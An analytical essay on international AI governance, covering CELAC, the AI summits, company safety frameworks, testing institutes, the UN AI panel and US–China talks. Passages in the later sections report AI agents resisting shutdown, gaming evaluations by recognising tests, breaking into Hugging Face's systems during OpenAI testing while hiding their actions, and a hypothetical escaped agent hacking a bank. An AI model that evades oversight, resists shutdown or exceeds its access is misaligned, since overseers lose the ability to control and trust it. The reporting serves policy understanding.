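CELAC's 33 members are all the independent states of the Americas except Canada and the United States. They launched it in Caracas in 2011 as a forum without the United States. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for about a year and its foreign ministry does most of the work, so the agenda changes with each presidency, and the next government may not pursue the same priorities.

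CELAC also works by consensus, and its member governments range from Cuba's to Milei's. Its presidents held no regular summit between January 2017 and September 2021, when disagreement over Venezuela was at its worst. Bolsonaro withdrew Brazil from its meetings in 2020, and Lula brought the country back in 2023. CELAC's loose structure has probably helped it survive, because members can stop attending and later return without having to renounce or ratify a treaty. China and the European Union also use it to hold meetings with the whole region.

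At the CELAC summit in Honduras in April 2025, the hosts declared the final text adopted by "sufficient consensus", although Argentina, Nicaragua and Paraguay did not support it. Paraguay objected that CELAC had no such rule. Most members were evidently tired of letting a few governments block a text, but they had not agreed on another way to decide.

CELAC's foreign ministers held an emergency video meeting the day after the United States captured Maduro in January 2026, but could not agree on a statement. Argentina's President Javier Milei had welcomed the operation, while Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay condemned it in a joint statement with Spain.

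## The AI summits and the network of national AI institutes

The international AI summits work much like CELAC. No treaty created them, they have no permanent secretariat, and each host government sets the agenda. Governments have held four since 2023. At the first, they jointly warned of catastrophic harm, while the fourth dealt mainly with investment and access to the technology. The early summits also produced a scientific report and a network of government institutes that test AI models, and both have continued between meetings.

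### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including Brazil and Chile, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and to meet again. The main diplomatic achievement was getting the United States and China to endorse the same text. As it told Parliament, the British government also launched the first national AI safety institute and announced a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

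South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more detailed statement. Both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Chile and Mexico signed the ministers' statement, but Brazil and China did not. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

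France and India co-chaired that summit in Paris in February 2025, and it produced no agreed thresholds. Its much wider agenda covered jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed it, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

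The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US government gave no detailed reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If both governments meant what they said, Britain wanted the text to do more about security, while the United States wanted governments to regulate less.

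India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the global South. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Indian government expected more than $200 billion of AI and deep-tech investment over two years. Some policymakers found the event more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralized oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American technology.

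The United States nevertheless endorsed the final declaration, as did China. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains the text and lists most of the signatories. Late additions brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The signatories are 89 countries and two international organizations. Nine of the countries are Latin American: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru.

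### How the wording on severe risk changed

| Summit | Countries that signed | United States | China | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | Refused | Signed | Praise for the earlier summits' safety work, but no specific severe risks |
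| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 | Signed | Signed | None |

The ministers at Seoul were the most specific about how a model could pose severe risks. They said it could give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". One sentence seems to derive from the Bletchley text. In 2023 governments called it urgent to deepen "our understanding of these potential risks", and in 2026 they called it important to deepen "our understanding of the potential security aspects". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

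Changes in Washington and in the hosts' priorities explain the weaker text better than the longer list of signatories does. The Trump administration had refused to sign in Paris, and India presumably found that the United States would sign only a text with few demands. The increase from 28 signatories to 89 may also have diluted the text, since a larger group has less in common. But the group at Seoul was already diverse, and Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all signed the strongest wording of the series there.

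### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists American firms such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. Others had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out how it would measure the risks of its most capable models. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also reported. Nobody outside the company had the power to check or enforce these commitments.

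Most of the companies kept their promise to publish frameworks, which was the easiest promise to verify. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, found 12 frameworks to assess in late 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and then missed the date it had set for the final version.

Stelling's team scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

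The scoring criteria demand more than the Seoul text does, so the low scores do not mean that the companies broke most of their promises. But a threshold for stopping was central to what the companies signed, and a promise to stop means little if the company has not decided when it applies. OpenAI further qualified its commitment in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. As with the fishing quota, each company fears that its restraint will reward a rival.

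The scores also measure documents, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave. The best evidence that the frameworks influence decisions comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It reports that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaching its Seoul commitments.

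At New Delhi, according to Nolan, companies also promised to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both promises could be useful to Latin America, but neither concerns severe risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that people had urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that the official outcome left out both topics.

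### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments requested at Bletchley has become the most durable result of the summits. Bengio's team published an interim version for Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second. The British AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

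More than 30 countries and international organizations, including Brazil, Chile, China and Mexico, nominated experts to comment on drafts. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The nominees advise the writers but cannot veto the text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to disown the findings.

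Bengio and colleagues organize the report around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments risk locking in ineffective rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The report does not recommend policies. It finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This is its most worrying finding for anyone hoping to verify an agreement.

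A yearly report also becomes outdated quickly. The 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR uses a different measure, but at the doubling time it found, task length grows about tenfold between annual editions. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in late 2025 to keep up with developments. The team also limited the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright largely to others, including the UN AI panel.

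### The institutes and their joint tests

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also declared that they intended to link their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No Latin American country was among them, although Chile and Mexico had promised in the ministers' statement to share good practice through institutes "or other relevant institutions". Proposals for a Latin American institute have not yet brought the region into the network.

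China is not a founding member either, although Chinese institutions do similar work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a safety benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the second version of a risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI.

The members' joint tests have taught them more about how to test than about which models are dangerous:

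- In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- In the second, in 2025, members tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and an AI system acting as judge did not always agree with human reviewers.
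- In the third, later that year, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, again concentrating on problems of method.

These findings are modest, but any agreement that relied on tests would need them. If two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different results, a company or government accused of crossing a threshold will dispute the measurement. Argentina and Brazil avoid much of this trouble because ABACC and the IAEA agree on procedures before they weigh any uranium.

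The institutes have no equivalent of ABACC's right to enter a nuclear plant. The first two joint exercises used models that anyone could download. An institute generally needs a company's consent to examine a closed model before its release, and the company can limit what the institute sees.

The members have also changed how they describe their purpose. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, emphasizing crime and national security and dropping work on bias. In June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave it the job of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology that he considered burdensome. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

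The new name omits "safety" but describes the joint tests fairly accurately. The narrower technical remit probably also made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, but it leaves the network with less of a mandate to advise governments on how to respond to bad test results.

### Whether small groups are the right place for this work

Small groups of governments can act faster than the UN. The British government announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it five months later. The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, but the General Assembly did not appoint one until February 2026. By then Bengio's team had already published two full reports. Few governments employ people who can test a frontier model, and adding 150 governments without such staff would hardly improve the tests.

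Leaders of rich countries still like this format. At the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, France, they invited the heads of frontier AI companies to join them, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Such a meeting lets a few governments talk directly with the firms that decide when to release a model.

The same advisory body made the best-known case against this arrangement in *Governing AI for Humanity*, its final report of September 2024. It examined seven leading initiatives outside the UN:

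- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20
- the Council of Europe's AI treaty
- declarations by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI
- the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement

Only seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 took part in none, including 25 of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean. The UN AI panel's more recent figure of 118 probably comes from this count.

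The count no longer reflects who attends. Seven of the 25 excluded Latin American and Caribbean states have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration: Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. All UN members could also join the UN AI dialogue in July 2026. But these states gained a place in the summits only after the summit texts had stopped including demanding commitments, and the institutes that do the technical work have not opened up as much.

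Exclusion also affects the substance of the institutes' work. For their second exercise, participating governments chose ten languages relevant to them, including Farsi, Malay and Telugu but not Spanish or Portuguese. As a member, Brazil or Mexico could have argued for including those two and contributed people to check the answers, so a somewhat larger group might have produced better evidence in this case.

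Widening the membership would not make anyone comply. At Seoul, ministers set themselves a deadline for proposals on risk thresholds and let it pass without consequences. Companies decide for themselves whether they have kept their commitments. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions, such as the EU and California, have started to turn some of the voluntary practices into legal requirements. The small groups may therefore be most useful for testing rules that legislatures can later turn into law, although those laws would bind only companies within their jurisdiction.

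Dependence on the host is harder to fix without a permanent secretariat, and no host has had to finish what its predecessor began. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, so safety is back on the agenda, at least in general terms. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape the programme. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

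## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

Each AI summit depends on its host, and few governments belong to the network of institutes. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for all member states, with a written mandate. The UN AI panel assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN AI dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments can discuss how to respond. Neither body can make rules. The General Assembly created both without a vote, but within six months the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

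### What resolution 79/325 allows

*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists seven mechanisms that the UN's advisory body on AI proposed in 2024, including a global AI fund, an exchange for technical standards and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Governments agreed to create two of the seven, the panel and the dialogue, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, which began in New York in January 2025.

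The outcome was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It sets out three steps for choosing the panel:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their independence.
2. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions and genders. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
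3. The General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in their personal capacity, so a member from Chile does not represent Chile's government.

The first 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, while Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each.

The panel writes one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on specific subjects. It works from existing research and does not test models itself. The resolution does not authorize it to enter laboratories or demand companies' records. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for example, that a model's safeguards fail more often in Spanish than in English, but it could not tell governments to keep the model off the market.

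The mandates of the panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a June 2025 draft in which negotiators made this limit explicit. The limit excludes military escalation, one of the dangers the major powers most need to discuss. This limit is also hard to apply to software, because a model that finds flaws in operating systems is as useful to an army as to a security company.

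The dialogue lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its seven subjects range from safe systems and human rights to open-source models. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary afterwards.

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, but the same morning it demanded one on a text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU welcomed the consensus on AI. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, warned others not to mistake its "considerable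 flexibility" in the talks for a retreat from its priorities, especially help with building technical capacity.

### The vote on the panel's members

When the Secretary-General's list of 40 names reached the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

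The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it regarded the ties of the panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, to Russian institutions as a possible conflict of interest.

The United States objected more to the UN's role than to the people on the list. According to The Republic, the two Americans on it are academics, the data-mining researcher Vipin Kumar and the retired linguist Martha Palmer. Both joined the panel. The panel has no power to regulate anything, so part of the complaint does not fit its mandate. Still, the work of scientific panels can help lead to rules. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. A government that wants no international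 rules on AI therefore has some reason to oppose a panel whose findings could be used to argue for them.

Supporters of the panel wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Mexico regretted that there had been a vote, as did Uruguay on behalf of the Group of 77.

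### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They had already briefed the General Assembly on 19 June. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published its remarks for that session as *EU Statement* (2026). The panel's members, who include researchers from Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, broadly agreed on the findings, although none had to endorse every point.

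The UN AI panel used its strongest language about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes violate them. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems increasingly recognize when they are being tested, as the International AI Safety Report had also found, and the panel warned that they are getting better at producing misleading results.

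The panel warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In February, governments had left the word "risk" out of their New Delhi declaration. The scientists could be blunter partly because they did not need governments' consent.

The report's seven domains include health, education, the economy, human rights and culture. The panel cites AlphaFold as a benefit of AI. The system has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers now use it. Among the harms, the panel cites chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes, which have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Le Poidevin reported that the panel was unsure whether productivity gains from AI would lead to broader growth or affect jobs.

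The panel found that dozens of instruments for ethical AI are already in use, but that they are fragmented and their effects are rarely measured. It described the institutions that could assess AI independently as "embryonic". British and American testing institutes probably learned little from the panel's report. Governments without such an institute gain more from it, because they would otherwise depend on foreign governments or AI companies for an assessment.

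The UN News article *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026) reports the panel's warning that effective global governance is still possible but may not remain so for long. However, the panel's mandate does not allow it to propose the rules that governments should adopt while there is still time.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, which it released on 21 September as world leaders were gathering in New York. The panel announced the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

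The panel uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if a system had a goal its developers did not intend, was capable of pursuing it, and operated in an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

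The panel drew two lessons from the breach. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. If that were the only problem, developers could prevent a repeat by isolating their tests better. The second, which the panel considered graver, is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own aims, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Better isolation would help against such agents for a while, but more capable ones might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

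In the panel's view, stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. This caution seems right, since a single incident can prove that something is possible without showing how often it will happen.

A fuller investigation could help establish how much each explanation contributed. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for an outside assessment. However, METR has stressed that its review will be brief and limited to specific questions, rather than a comprehensive inquiry into root causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The UN AI panel cannot order such an inquiry, because its mandate gives it no access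 to OpenAI's records. The panel knows only what companies and outside researchers disclose about incidents inside companies.

In its brief, the panel also sees the regulatory challenge moving from models to agents. A safety test before release examines a model, but an agent can cause harm later, when someone gives it new tools or access to other systems. The panel warns that a local failure could spread across borders and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It points to practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but doubts these will be enough for more autonomous systems.

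Without the power to issue briefs, the panel would have had to wait for its next annual report, due in May 2027, to give governments this assessment.

### The first dialogue, in Geneva

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first UN AI dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. More than 1,000 organizations from industry, civil society and research also took part. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Two other large digital conferences took place in Geneva that week, which may explain some of the difference.

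Even the lower figure is equivalent to more than four-fifths of the UN's membership. The UN had promoted the meeting as the first at which "every country has a seat at the table of AI". That was a fair description of who could attend, but attending a two-day meeting gives a government little influence over how a company in California trains its models.

Participants had two broad concerns. One was human rights, including the protection of children, which European governments tend to emphasize. The other was access to the technology, meaning computing power, data, skills and the money to pay for them. The South Centre, a Geneva-based organization of developing countries, voiced the second concern. Its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress.

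Concerns about rights and access overlap in practice. A health ministry that cannot test a medical chatbot in its patients' languages will struggle to protect their rights, however good its laws are. But a government that starts from rights usually asks others to accept limits on how they use AI, while one that starts from access asks richer states and companies to share something valuable. Each side can support the other's principle without agreeing to pay for it or be bound by it.

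López and Tammsaar included both in their summary and did not rank them. They noted calls to move beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, which perhaps comes closest to connecting the two. They also reported support for more investment in computing power and skills, and for closer cooperation. CADE found these "emerging areas of convergence" in the summary. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it is better evidence of what people discussed than of what states would accept.

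AI remained prominent at the UN after Geneva. At the General Assembly's annual debate in September, more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua.

### The vote on Russia's draft

In November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee (the Second Committee) voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI governance. All 193 UN members sit on the committee, and its resolutions go to the full Assembly for final adoption. Members were much more divided than in the February vote.

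| Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Creation of the panel and dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russia's draft in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Mills recalls that the United States had itself led the March 2024 resolution, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions in the November vote, a figure taken from the UN's press release. Russian media, citing Russia's deputy envoy, reported 42.

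The text was fairly mild. It would endorse the UN as a forum for discussing how civilian AI can serve development, and it addressed support for the panel and the dialogue. According to Kommersant, one of its 13 points called for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the text.

Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft had won support from countries that want to build their digital future without taking orders from a handful of states and corporations. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and development aid. Russia also denied that the draft would duplicate existing UN work. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating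 AI and setting its rules.

The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact) before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom said the vote proved that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against.

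Some governments outside the two camps worried about the panel and dialogue themselves. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given both bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries need to take part properly in the second dialogue.

Chumakov presented the result as a victory over the West, but 104 states voted against the draft or abstained, 25 more than supported it. The totals are also an imperfect measure of support for a UN role in AI, because states opposed the draft for different reasons. The EU had welcomed the panel in February and opposed the draft partly to protect a process already under way, whereas the United States objects to the panel and dialogue altogether. Russia's sponsorship probably also lost the draft some votes because of the war in Ukraine, although no opponent gave this as a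 reason in the reported debate.

The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December. If members vote as they did in committee, the resolution will pass as a recommendation, with about two-fifths of UN members in favor.

### What the second dialogue has to deliver

The next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task than the first. Under paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, its co-chairs must consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

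According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the previous draft of the resolution provided for the diplomats in charge of the Compact's review to lead formal negotiations on a declaration. The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration. This lowers the stakes for reluctant governments but leaves open what form a common understanding would take and what happens if states cannot reach one.

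The co-chairs can work from the summary of the Geneva meeting and the panel's first full annual report. An agreed list of subjects, such as testing, incident reporting and support for poorer countries, would meet the wording of paragraph 8, but it would be more useful if it also specified who should do what next. A common format for reporting incidents would be one of the easier priorities to agree on, because every government gains from comparable reports. Access to computing power would be harder, since only a few governments and companies have much of it to offer.

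A lack of funding could limit who takes part. The UN is already short of funds, and the resolution directs the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources. It also encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, including for travel. If poorer countries do not receive travel support, the consultations could be formally open to every country while the delegations that can afford specialists do most of the drafting.

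The review could also decide the future of the panel and the dialogue, because paragraph 12 allows the Assembly to consider then whether their terms of reference should continue. The current panel members serve until February 2029, but a government that dislikes the panel could use the review to press for a narrower mandate well before that date. The dispute over Russia's draft was partly about who gets to shape the review and when.

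### Does universal membership help?

Supporters of the UN route argue that a technology that affects everyone needs rules that everyone has had a chance to shape. The case is stronger for countries that the other initiatives left out. Their officials are more likely to trust an assessment if scientists from their own region helped write it, and more likely to apply a rule they helped make. Both claims are plausible, but it is too early to test them. Governments using the panel's findings when they write laws or buy AI systems would be evidence for them.

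Critics answer that 193 governments can agree only on what the most reluctant of them will accept. The history of resolution 79/325 gives them some support, since governments excluded military AI and gave up the negotiated declaration to adopt it without a vote. Voting lets sponsors keep their text, but the sponsors of Russia's draft lost the agreement of most states with advanced AI industries.

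The objection is much weaker against the panel. The panel has members from every region, yet it warned of catastrophic outcomes and published a critical brief about an incident at one of the most powerful American AI companies. Wide membership leads to a weak text mainly when every member has to consent to the wording. The panel avoids this because governments have a say in choosing its experts but not in writing its findings. The findings do not need UN approval, and the resolution gives governments no right to edit them.

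A smaller group would not necessarily do better. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that called for mandatory testing of frontier AI before deployment and raised the possibility of an international oversight body modelled on the IAEA. Mills reports that China, the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign. The declaration is much more demanding than anything the UN dialogue has produced, but it does not commit the countries where most frontier models are built.

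Although 117 countries voted for the panel, the United States still does not accept that the UN should assess AI, and American companies can ignore the panel's findings without breaking any rule. For now, the panel can influence them only indirectly, through the laws and purchasing decisions of governments that take its advice. Governments cannot edit the panel's findings, but the panel still partly depends on them because it needs enough support in the General Assembly to survive the 2027 review.

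## United States–China talks on AI and China's proposals

UN bodies cannot bind the United States and China, where most frontier AI comes from, but the two countries have also been talking directly. Both have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. An American official has since described a broader understanding on military AI, but it does not appear in China's account.

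### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI at their summit in California in November 2023, according to AFP's *Xi, Biden agree to restart high-level military-to-military talks* (2023). Specialists thought nuclear command was the natural place to begin. One of them said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

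American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint text. American officials raised China's misuse of AI. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and called the UN the main channel for global AI rules. The two governments still disagree on these issues.

According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that November "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. In The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand control to AI and called human control "a good place to start".

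The Lima understanding covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system using radar and satellite data wrongly reported 50 incoming missiles, a president who ordered a launch ten minutes later would still have kept human control over the decision, even though the false report was the reason for it. The understanding also has no verification. Its main value is that both governments published it, so neither can easily deny having accepted it.

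### The dialogue and the channel

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two passages on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

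The two governments used different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's list calls it AI throughout. The difference does not affect the channel, but it is an example of one government announcing an agreement that the other's text does not confirm.

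*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account of the leaders' talks, Xi also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither list contains a promise to limit what either country builds.

### What an incident channel can do

The usual comparison is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carried typed text rather than speech. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that American planes were flying there only to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

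An AI channel could serve the same purpose. Suppose an agent that an American company is testing escapes onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese bank. The bank sees an intrusion from American addresses and reports it to Beijing, which has to decide whether it was an attack. If the company tells Washington promptly, Washington can use the channel to explain that it was an accident, list the addresses involved and say how to block them. The Hugging Face breach was similar, although that company was not in a rival country.

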